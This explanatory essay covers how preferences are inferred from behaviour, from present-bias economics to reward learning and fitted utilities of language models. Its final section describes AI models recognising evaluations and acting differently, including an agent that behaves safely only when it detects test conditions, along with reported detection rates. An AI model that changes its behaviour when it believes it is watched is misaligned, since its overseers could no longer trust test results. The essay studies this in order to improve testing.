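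Suppose students decide whether to take a course. The effort is the same in both towns, but the course raises next year's earnings by 2 units in one town and by 5 in the other. For softmax agents, the log odds of taking the course are the immediate reward plus *κβ* times next year's gain. If the log odds are 1.2 higher in the second town, *κβ* = 1.2/3 = 0.4.

From more towns of this kind, the analyst would learn only the same product. To separate the factors, the analyst needs a later gain. Suppose a third town differs from the first only in that the course also brings 3 units in two years' time, whatever the students do in between. This gain has weight *κβ*². If it raises the log odds by 0.6, then *β* is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5, and *κ* is 0.8.

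People usually make other choices in between, and then today's decision also depends on how they expect to behave later. Economists call people sophisticated if they correctly foresee their own present bias, and naive if they expect to have none. Partially naive people expect to be less biased than they will be, so the analyst must estimate a third factor, the bias they expect.

### A proof that proved too little

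In 2015 Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed to have solved the identification problem for partially naive people, and used their model to study decisions about whether to have a mammogram. Their main result was that, with enough exclusion restrictions, "almost all" data sets the model can generate determine the rewards and all three factors. Many later papers cited this result, but Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that its proof establishes nothing about identification.

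In the proof, the choices give one equation for each unknown reward. The three factors are also unknown, so adding four independent exclusion restrictions gives more equations than unknowns. Fang and Wang then used a theorem which implies that, under a certain rank condition, such a system has no solution for almost all conceivable data. But the true parameters must fit data that came from the model, and Fang and Wang concluded that for almost all such data, no other parameters fit.

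The mistake is in the words "almost all", because the theorem allows exceptions that make up a negligible share of all conceivable data. If the model has more equations than unknowns, all the data it can generate fall within that share, so the theorem does not apply to any of the data sets Fang and Wang needed it for.

Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with two tiny models. In the first, the analyst measures a single unknown *a* twice. Almost all pairs of numbers are inconsistent with the model, and any consistent pair, such as 6 and 6, determines *a*. In the second, the analyst measures the sum *a*₁ + *a*₂ three times. Almost all sets of three numbers are inconsistent with this model too, but consistent readings such as 6, 6 and 6 determine only the sum, not *a*₁ or *a*₂. Both models have one more equation than unknowns and satisfy the conditions of Fang and Wang's argument. As with the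 order condition for supply and demand, having enough equations does not guarantee that the unknowns can be identified.

The comment also corrects smaller errors. Fang and Wang counted too many restrictions, since an excluded variable with two values gives one equality between rewards, not two. They also did not check the rank condition, although the proof would fail either way. The comment itself mistakenly describes sophisticated people as expecting no future bias, which is the definition of naive people, but this does not affect its argument.

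The comment shows only that nobody had proved Fang and Wang's parameters identifiable, not that they are unidentifiable. For people without present bias, one exclusion restriction generally leaves a finite number of possible discount factors, and in some models, including Rust's bus model, it leaves exactly one. For sophisticated people, Abbring and colleagues show that two restrictions leave at most *J*² pairs of factors in a model with *J* states and no final period, apart from some exceptional cases. The bound comes from a classical theorem about how often two polynomial curves can cross. It follows if we write the equations in terms of *κβ* and *β*, but the paper writes them in terms of *κ* and *β*, which doubles their degree, so the theorem gives a weaker bound. For partially naive people the general question remained open, although Aprajit Mahajan and coauthors had solved a three-period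 case under particular restrictions.

### A precise product and two vague factors

Even when the two factors are identifiable in principle, they can be very hard to estimate. Abbring and colleagues simulated people with a *κ* of 0.8 and a *β* of 0.5 who make choices in three periods. Their method recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities. But when they generated 100 data sets of a million people each, the estimates were scattered along the curve *κβ* = 0.4, so the data determined the product fairly well but each factor poorly. This happens because the factors appear in the equations almost entirely as a product, and only one term separates them.

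Whether this matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict. Suppose someone will choose next year between 1 unit immediately and 2.2 units a year later. With a *κ* of 0.8 and a *β* of 0.5, she now prefers the larger amount, because the extra year's delay reduces its value to 2.2 × 0.5, or 1.1, compared with 1 for the smaller amount. Next year, present bias will reduce the 1.1 to 0.88, and she will take the 1 unit. If she foresees this, she would pay something now to remove the early option. Someone with no present bias and a *β* of 0.4 has the same *κβ* but values the later payment at 0.88 both now and next year. She prefers the 1 unit at both times, so she would pay nothing to remove it. An analyst who knows only the product therefore cannot predict who will want a savings account that blocks early withdrawals.

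Abbring and colleagues suggest that demand for such commitments would be better evidence of present bias, because it depends directly on the preference reversal. They knew of no study that had formally used this demand to identify this kind of model. Even a reversal is evidence of present bias only under an assumption about tastes, since someone who takes one apple today may be hungrier today than they expect to be in a year.

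They also looked for present bias in margarine purchases. The price of a rival brand should not affect how much a household enjoys its usual brand, but it helps predict future prices, so it can serve as the excluded variable. The data provided 3,400 such restrictions. An earlier study of the same purchases, which assumed no present bias, had estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41, which taken literally means that shoppers care less than half as much about next week as about this week. Shoppers may be strongly present-biased, or they may just not think about future margarine prices. The paper's introduction reports that the separate factors were hard to estimate here too, but the posted version omits the results because the surviving authors could not access the data.

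### Knowing one part of the answer

We can also separate two unknowns by learning one from another source. For example, if we know that an insurance buyer would lose 5,000, and they would pay at most 100 for cover, we can infer that they believe the risk is 2 percent.

Games help separate what people want from how they err because the rules define the reward. Rawat and Rust give the example of chess, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A player who cares only about the result and refuses a draw must think she is more likely to win than to lose. If players lose most of the games in which they refuse a draw, they are overconfident. But this conclusion assumes that they care only about the result, and some may have refused because they enjoy playing.

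The analyst can also ask people what they expect, an approach Manski has championed. If the insurance buyer says the risk is 2 percent, the feared loss is 5,000. This replaces an assumption about beliefs with a weaker one, that people report the beliefs they act on.

The same problem affects the people who judge AI systems. In an early experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating each rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened.

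In their model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball and whether it moved smoothly. Each feature has an unknown value, and the rating is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. Suppose she thinks one video shows a smooth grasp and rates it 5, and thinks another shows a smooth movement without a grasp and rates it 2. A grasp is then worth 3 to her, even if the hand never touched the ball in either video and was only held in front of it in the first. An engineer who attributed the ratings to what actually happened would conclude that she gives 3 points for holding the hand in front of the ball.

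The evaluator's beliefs must also vary enough. If she thought that every smooth movement ended in a grasp, and that no other movement did, we could infer only the sum of the values she places on smoothness and grasping from her ratings. Lang and Forré prove a version of the rank condition in which the ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour if the evaluator's beliefs, written as vectors, span all the combinations of features that can occur.

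This result assumes that the engineer knows the evaluator's features and beliefs exactly, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. They show that a broader belief model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

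A more ambitious approach is to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and coauthors tried this in 2019, in work that Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first attempt. They represented the planner by a flexible model with many parameters, started it close to a softmax planner, and fitted it to the behaviour of an agent with systematic biases. The starting point acts as a normative assumption, because it favours explanations in which the agent is roughly rational over those in which it does the opposite of what it wants. Another option is to train the planner on tasks where the reward is known and then use it where the reward is unknown. This assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks, which is an exclusion restriction.

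### Errors in the behavioural model

An analyst may instead list specific biases and accept that the list is incomplete. Jacob Steinhardt (2018), in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, warns that this can go wrong even when the model predicts well. The fitting procedure adjusts the unobserved quantities until the predictions match the data, so their estimated values also reflect whatever the model leaves out.

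In Steinhardt's example, shoppers prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the day's temperature. To add numbers of our own, suppose 90 percent of shoppers choose a cold drink on warm days and 30 percent on cool days, and half the days are warm. A softmax model without the day's temperature fits the overall figure of 60 percent by making the two kinds of drink almost equally attractive, although few shoppers are close to indifferent on a warm day. If most warm days fell on weekends, a model that included the day of the week would wrongly assign weekend shoppers different tastes.

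The discount factor can absorb errors in the same way. When Abbring and colleagues fitted a model without present bias to their simulated people, the fitted discount factor was 0.40, the product of the two true factors. That is the right weight for a reward one period away, but for a reward five periods away the true weight is 0.025 and the fitted one is 0.010. An analyst using the fitted model who saw people working towards the later reward would think they valued it about two and a half times as much as they do.

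Small errors in the behavioural model can also cause large errors in the inferred reward when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose again that the bus manager has a discount factor of 0.9 and that running an old engine costs him 2 a year. An analyst who knows the replacement costs but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will still infer a cost of about 2. But suppose the manager must also lend the government 90 this year whenever his engine will be old next year, and gets 100 back next year. At his discount factor the loan is worth nothing, so he behaves as before. At 0.91, each loan seems to bring a profit of 1. To explain why the manager does not let more engines grow old, the analyst will infer that running an old engine costs about 3, an error of 50 percent.

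Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred quantity by whether it predicts well in many different situations, including those an intervention would create. A model of drink preferences that ignores temperature would fail this test in a heatwave. One reader of the essay objected that a sufficiently capable learner would notice such failures and try other models until one fitted. This works well as an answer to errors that affect predictions, but it does not help with the chess beginner, because the degenerate explanations of her play predict her moves perfectly in every situation.

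### Do people already share the missing assumptions?

Despite the impossibility result, people constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong takes this as grounds for optimism in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose. It seems we could tell which by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does after glimpsing his cards.

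Armstrong replies that this works only because we assume Alice is human. An agent could want love and still act exactly like someone who wants money in every situation, but people are not like that. We all make similar assumptions about one another, for example that being drunk impairs judgement. So Armstrong thinks researchers can extract the assumptions people already use and give them to the machine, without having to derive the right ones from first principles. This is a reasonable hope for inferring what people want, but it helps less with an AI system, which may be the kind of agent these assumptions rule out.

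In the discussion below the essay, a sceptic answers that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting the preferences. The rules people use to judge one another are also hidden, and people apply them imperfectly. If I misjudge what you want, a machine that copies my method will copy my mistake. To correct the mistake, it would need to know how my judgement fails, which is the original problem.

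Armstrong concedes that the one task is no easier than the other, but denies that either is impossible. The impossibility result covers only behaviour, and two algorithms that behave identically can work differently inside. Armstrong proposes looking in the brain for the models people make of their situation and for the outcomes they label there as better or worse. The sceptic points out that this needs further assumptions about which labels count. For example, when I imagine what you want, my brain contains your preferences as well as mine, and a machine would have to tell them apart. The sceptic also doubts that neuroscience can do this within ten years, but still considers it the most promising way to learn what people value.

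## Asking a language model to choose: is there a stable objective to find?

An observer can ask an agent to choose between two alternatives instead of watching it act. AI companies collect such choices by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking them to pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward function to many of these choices and train a language model to score well on it. Researchers have also asked language models themselves to make such choices, to find out what objective, if any, explains their answers.

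The usual choice rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the softmax with two options. If two answers have rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the rater picks the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Suppose raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 73 percent of comparisons, and answer 2 to answer 3 equally often. The log odds of 73 percent are 1, so each answer's reward is 1 higher than the next answer's. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit, and so do 102, 101 and 100. Either way, raters should prefer answer 1 to answer 3 in 88 percent of comparisons, because the log odds are then 2. If they actually prefer it in 60 percent, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

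Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so rewards can be inferred only up to a separate unknown constant for each prompt. If the rewards for two answers to one prompt differ by 3, they could be 3 and 0 or −7 and −10, and the data don't show whether either answer is better than an answer to another prompt. This is harmless if the reward is used only to pick the best answer to each prompt. It matters if a system can influence which prompt comes next, for example by steering a conversation towards questions whose answers happen to have high fitted rewards.

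### Comparisons and behaviour leave different gaps

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward when the data are unlimited and the observer knows the choice rule. The table gives the results for rewards that depend only on the state and action, excluding steps that never occur.

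| Data | What stays undetermined | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| A softmax agent's behaviour | Potential shaping | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behaviour | Nothing | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of short stretches | The scale, and sometimes almost everything except the order | Not always |

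The bus manager's rewards A and B differed by potential shaping. He never chooses whether to start a year with a new or an old engine, so we cannot tell from his behaviour which he prefers. But we could ask him whether he would rather pay to replace an old engine or a new one, ignoring everything that happens afterwards. Under reward A both cost 5, so a softmax manager would pick each half the time. Under reward B the old engine costs 1 and the new one 5, so he would pick the old one 98 percent of the time.

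Noisy answers can reveal more about the strength of someone's preferences than perfect ones. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 1.5 to one person and 0, 1 and 10 to another. If neither makes mistakes, both give the same answers to every paired comparison of these outcomes. Yet the first should refuse to swap the middle outcome for an even chance of the best or the worst, and the second should accept. If their answers follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the first picks the best outcome over the middle one only 62 percent of the time, while the second almost always does. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring preference strength this way relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If raters make mistakes because they are tired, for example, the frequency of mistakes reflects their tiredness rather than how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

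A reward learned in one environment may also fail in another, especially if it can depend on what happens after the action. Suppose the manager gains 1 when a new engine he keeps stays new and loses 1 when it ages. On the original routes the two outcomes are equally likely, so the gains and losses average to zero and don't affect his choices. On the longer routes every new engine he keeps ages, so he loses 1 each time. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can take this form, behaviour in the first environment puts essentially no limit on the reward wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Asking him to compare the two outcomes directly would reveal that he values them differently.

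### Fitting a utility to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied paired comparisons to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed the model two descriptions at a time and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and the model had to answer A or B. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

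They then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model values each outcome. Their formula treats the utility of outcome *x* as a normally distributed quantity with mean *μ*ₓ and variance *σ*ₓ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84 percent of the time. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Because the comparisons link all 500 outcomes, there is one unknown constant for the whole list.

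Utilities fitted to the choices of larger models predicted held-out choices more accurately. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x*) also fell with model size, to below 1 percent in the largest models. Random answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The largest models' free-form answers, for example about which painting to save from a fire, matched their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

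Mazeika and colleagues' most disturbing results were exchange rates between lives. They described the utility of saving *N* people from a group as *a* ln *N* + *b*, and used this formula to calculate how many people from one group were worth as much as one person from another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life.

Such a rate depends on both the model's preference between nationalities, *b*₁ − *b*₂, and its sensitivity to the number of lives, *a*. If *a* is the same for both groups, the rate is e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*). If *b*₁ − *b*₂ is 0.23, the rate is 10 when *a* is 0.1 but only 1.6 when *a* is 0.5. A weak preference between nationalities can therefore produce an extreme rate if the model barely responds to the number of lives.

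### Option order, framing and the missing neutral answer

When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick option A whichever outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to choose, so they average over both orders of the options, which records these cases as ties. As evidence, they show that averaging produces utilities that predict held-out choices much better.

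But averaging would also improve the predictions if the models just tended to favour one letter, and in that case it would hide real preferences. Suppose that a preference for *x* over *y* adds 1 to the log odds of choosing *x*, and that labelling either outcome option A adds 3 to the log odds of choosing it. The model picks *x* 98 percent of the time when it is option A and 12 percent when it is option B. The average of 55 percent looks close to indifference, although the model would pick *x* 73 percent of the time if the labels had no effect.

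Mazeika and colleagues also repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and wordings, and in the middle of long software tasks. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that close comparisons are. The list includes outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroids, so the correlation would hardly fall if outcomes with similar utilities changed places.

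Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the effect of forcing a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries, once on a four-point scale and once on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. On the four-point scale it favoured some countries over others, as it had in the earlier study. On the five-point scale it chose "no preference" for every pair.

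A model may give the neutral answer and still have a preference, just as a prejudiced person may tick "no preference" on a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a bias if asked outright. Still, a preference that disappears when the model can decline to express one is poor evidence that it would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking the models to explain their reasoning first greatly changed which cultural values they seemed to favour in cover letters.

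The question in *Utility Engineering* also does not specify what happens to the people in the other option. It asks the model to compare two states of the world, and a report that people were saved can imply other facts about the world. Someone who hears that people survived a building collapse in a country with strict building codes also learns that a building collapsed there. One reader reran the experiment with the published code, adding to each option that the people in the other one die. GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about six American lives for one Japanese life to less than two. The paper's lead author replied that the team had meant the model to compare pieces of news. He agreed that the models have no single utility function, since letting them reason first also brings the rates much closer to one, but maintained that their utilities are still meaningful.

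### Checking whether any utility fits

Before asking which utility a set of choices reveals, we can check whether any utility fits them. A utility fits strict paired choices exactly when the choices contain no cycles. Economists have a similar test for purchases. Rawat traces it from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 to a theorem Sydney Afriat proved in 1967.

A purchase implies that the buyer likes the chosen bundle at least as much as any other they could have afforded. Suppose apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, and someone spends 10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves when 4 apples and 2 loaves would have cost only 8. The prices then swap, and they spend 10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves, although 2 apples and 4 loaves would now cost 8. If they always prefer more food, each purchase implies a strict preference for the bundle they bought over the other one, so no utility function can explain both.

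The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids such contradictions, including those that arise through a chain of purchases. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some continuous, concave and increasing utility function fits the purchases. When data violate the axiom, economists often calculate the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. In the example, the index is 0.8 because each rejected bundle cost 80 percent of what the buyer spent.

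Passing the test does not identify the utility, because many utilities can fit the same finite data (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026). Some data also pass too easily. If the buyer had chosen 6 apples and 2 loaves at the first prices and 2 apples and 6 loaves at the second, neither bundle would have been affordable at the prices where the buyer chose the other, so the purchases could not contradict each other. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) describes a way to measure this weakness in data that pass, by finding the smallest change in the budgets that would have produced a violation. A larger change means a weaker test.

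*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied the axiom and the efficiency index to GPT, using 25 decisions in each domain. Mazeika and colleagues count it among several studies showing that language models can choose rationally in small, constrained tasks. But Rawat notes that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, model version and subject, and treats them as diagnostics of a particular system rather than evidence of a stable utility.

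Money allows another consistency check. If a model values one offer at 200 dollars more than another, it should also give 200 dollars as the compensation it would need to accept the worse one. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable utility in dollars could reproduce models' average answers to both kinds of question, and found that the answers did not agree.

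Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 100 outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had the models choose between every version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a more desirable version less often than a less desirable one. On average, only 59.5 percent of the seven-version sequences met this standard, ranging from 10 to 80 percent across 16 model configurations. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time.

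Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25, 54 and 41 percent, from smallest to largest. With reasoning, they scored 58, 74 and 59 percent.

This standard is strict in that a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but a flat sequence passes, so a model that ignored the differences between versions would score 100 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but also the smallest share of sequences with a significant trend, 58 percent, so some of its apparent coherence may come from insensitivity to those differences.

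Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple formula in which the chance of choosing an outcome changes steadily with its version number. Given one held-out case where the model had chosen the outcome and one where it had not, the formula gave the first a higher probability 92 percent of the time. This fell to 66 percent after they shuffled the version numbers. So a utility can predict a model's choices well even though no utility fits them exactly.

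### One objective, several or none

Clearance describes how quickly the body removes a drug. It exists whether or not anyone measures it, and measurements from blood and urine should agree on it. Clearance can change, for instance when the kidneys fail, but doctors can trace the change to its cause. A language model may have no objective that is stable in this way. It learns from text by a vast number of people with different aims, and a short instruction can make it answer as any of them would.

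Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a model's utilities by telling it that it was a particular politician. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between those for Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. One model can therefore yield very different utilities, which depend on both the model and its instructions.

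*Revealed Rationality* suggests fixing a role within each set of questions and testing for consistency within that role. This could give a well-defined utility for each role, but to predict behaviour an observer would also need to know which role the model will adopt in use.

The roles may still share an internal signal for how much the current persona favours a task, even though they favour different tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities to seven personas, including a slacker and a sadist. It also trained probes, simple formulas that predict a persona's utilities from the model's internal activity. For every pair of personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's utilities better than the correlation between their utilities would suggest.

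If we let the utility depend freely enough on the role, the wording and the order of the options, some utility will fit any set of answers, and we can always say the model has a single objective. In the same way, we can always suppose that the beginner at chess wants to make exactly the moves she makes. The claim that a model has a stable objective is therefore informative only if we decide in advance which influences the utility can't depend on.

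The exclusion restriction is then that the order of the options may affect the answer, but not how much the model values each outcome. Economists often struggle to test such restrictions, but this one is much easier to test because a researcher can ask the same model the same question in hundreds of forms. So far, it seems to hold fairly well for broad rankings of very different outcomes, but badly for fine comparisons and exchange rates between outcomes.

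### A useful summary or an artefact of the questions

A fitted utility can be useful even if nothing inside the model corresponds to it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked the models for the probability that the patient was ill, then used the logit to estimate how each model weighed a missed disease against a false alarm.

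If a model choosing between the two diagnoses switches to "ill" once the probability of disease it reports passes 20 percent, its choices imply that a missed disease is four times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability it acts on at that point is actually one third, a missed disease is only twice as bad. The estimate therefore depends on the model reporting the beliefs it acts on. Economists make the same assumption when they ask people what they expect. The choices determine how bad the errors are relative to each other, but not in absolute terms.

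The models' decisions were largely but not perfectly consistent. Yamin and colleagues found that the fitted costs were still useful for predicting how much a change to a model's costs would improve its decisions. The fitted costs also described the models' decisions much better than the models' own accounts did. All the models had difficulty reporting the costs that explained their choices and adopting costs specified in the prompt. For a hospital that wants to know how a model weighs missed diseases against false alarms, fitted costs are a better guide than asking the model.

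Fitted utilities are much worse at predicting a different kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first replicated the earlier result on seven newer models, where fitted utilities predicted an average of 94 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used one outcome the model had ranked high and one it had ranked low.

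Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better work, since 76.8 percent of the time they preferred entries written after an instruction to try hard. The models did respond somewhat to the sponsor. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work to work with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time.

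One explanation is that many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good. In three of the four domains every outcome involved saving lives, and a person who would rather save one group might work equally hard to save another. But Zhou and Ackerman also report that the work was no better when a highly ranked outcome was offered than when nothing was, which this explanation does not account for. Their result is strong evidence against treating the fitted utility as a general motive for the model's work.

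For now, the safest use of a fitted utility is to predict more choices of the same kind. Someone who wants to know how a model will handle diagnoses should fit a utility to diagnoses it makes in the same format and role as in actual use, not to its answers on an unrelated subject such as kayaks. Even this assumes that the model decides the same way outside an experiment.

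## A model that can tell it is being tested

An experiment predicts an agent's behaviour elsewhere only if the agent behaves the same way in both places. Drivers slow down for a speed camera they can see, so even accurate readings from it can be a poor guide to speeds a mile further on. Current AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and at least some of them behave differently when they do. Someone testing such a model is worse off than the analyst who studied the bus manager. The analyst knew the manager's policy but not his reward, whereas the tester may not know even the model's policy in ordinary use.

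### Alignment testing as an identifiability problem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the definition of identifiability to tests of AI models. The unknown is a hypothesis *θ*, which specifies how the model would behave in every possible interaction. An evaluation regime *E* is a finite test procedure, such as a benchmark, that determines which interaction histories the evaluators can observe. The model also receives a signal *z*, which is any information correlated with the regime, such as the formatting of a prompt. The signal need not reveal the regime with certainty. The model's policy, *π*(*a*|*h*, *z*), can depend on both the history *h* and the signal.

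A hypothesis is verifiable under *E* if no other hypothesis is observationally equivalent to it in that regime. Santos-Grueiro calls a set of equivalent hypotheses an indistinguishability set. However well a model performs, the test can identify only the set its hypothesis belongs to.

The main theorem has three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
- In some of the hypotheses, the policy depends on the signal.
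- At least two hypotheses have policies that coincide on the tested histories and differ elsewhere.

It proves that no behavioural test in that regime can separate those two hypotheses. The probability of any test record depends on the evaluators' inputs, the signals that occur in tests and the model's policy. The two hypotheses agree on all of these, so they give every record the same probability.

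The first assumption holds for any real test, and the second is mild for a language model, since anything in a prompt can affect its answer. The third is strong. It assumes that a rival hypothesis matches the model's behaviour throughout the test, and it follows almost immediately that the test can't rule the rival out. Santos-Grueiro defends this assumption on the grounds that large models can represent a vast range of policies. That makes it plausible that such rivals exist, but training makes some policies far more likely than others, and the theorem gives no probabilities. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small open model to behave differently depending on whether its instructions described a test, which shows that a model can learn such a policy but not that ordinary training would produce one.

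A simulation in the same paper illustrates the theorem. An agent has to cross a grid that contains lava and a bridge. The bridge always has guardrails in testing, but in use half the layouts lack them. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second failed 0.008 percent. In use, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second failed 48.4 percent.

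The second agent takes the shortcut to save steps. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that never learned to find its way without guardrails. The theorem covers both agents, and the test results would not show whether an agent had an ulterior objective or a gap in its training.

### What awareness adds to the ordinary limits of testing

Finite tests never prove a universal claim. A bridge that has carried a thousand lorries may still collapse under the next one. The theorem's proof doesn't use the second assumption, so the theorem would apply equally to a system that received no signal. On its own, therefore, the theorem does not show that evaluation awareness makes testing any worse.

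But evaluators often need only a limit on the failure rate, not a universal guarantee. Suppose they draw 3,000 tasks at random from ordinary use, and a model that cannot tell it is being tested handles all of them properly. They can then be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such tasks. With 30,000 successes, the limit falls to about 1 in 10,000. Because more data lower the limit, this is a problem of practical identifiability.

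If the model may behave differently whenever it detects a test, the 3,000 successes, or even 3 million, are compatible with any failure rate in use. Evaluation awareness can therefore turn a practical identifiability problem into a structural one.

This happens only if the model receives signals in use that never occur in tests. The proof requires the two hypotheses to agree for every signal that the tests contain. A small share of tests that look exactly like use can therefore expose a policy that the other tests miss. In the grid example, the agent that takes shortcuts fails in about 97 percent of layouts without guardrails. If 1 percent of the test layouts had had no guardrails, it would have failed about 1 percent of its test episodes, roughly a hundred times as often as the safe agent.

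Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between test and use. The regime can affect the model's actions only through what the model observes, so the actions can't contain more information about the regime than the observations do. Let *I* be the mutual information between the observations and the regime, which measures how much the observations reduce uncertainty about which regime it is. If test and use are equally likely, the probability of any action differs between them by at most

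√(2*I*),

with *I* measured in natural units. Suppose the only clue is a quirk of formatting that points to the right regime 55 percent of the time. *I* is then about 0.005, and the limit is 10 percentage points. If the clue is always right, *I* is 0.69 and the formula gives a number above 1, which is no limit at all.

A limit of 10 percentage points is reassuring about common faults but useless for an action that would be a disaster if it happened once in 10,000 uses. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the evaluators would need a clue that was right no more than 50.005 percent of the time. The model also sees the task itself, so a test built around a rare temptation, such as an unguarded password, is easier to recognise.

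### How often models notice

The most recent figures come from three sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

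| Model | Measurement | Rate | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research looked for mentions of being evaluated in the model's written reasoning, in six test environments | 41.1% at a very high reasoning setting, 50.6% at the highest | GPT-5.5: 27.7% at the very high setting |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI looked for awareness in the written reasoning on simulated coding tasks | 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% |
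| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic looked in the model's internal activity for signs that treating the situation as a test shaped a choice | 43% of audit transcripts | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI measured how often the model correctly identified tests | 80% | Its predecessor: 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI measured how often the model disclosed awareness | 2.3% of interactions | Its predecessor: 11% |

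These rates measure different things, so the 43 percent for Mythos 5.2 doesn't mean it notices tests less often than Astra. When models are measured by the same method, the newer one usually scores higher. The exception is disclosure, which was lower for Opus 4.6 than for its predecessor, although recognition was higher.

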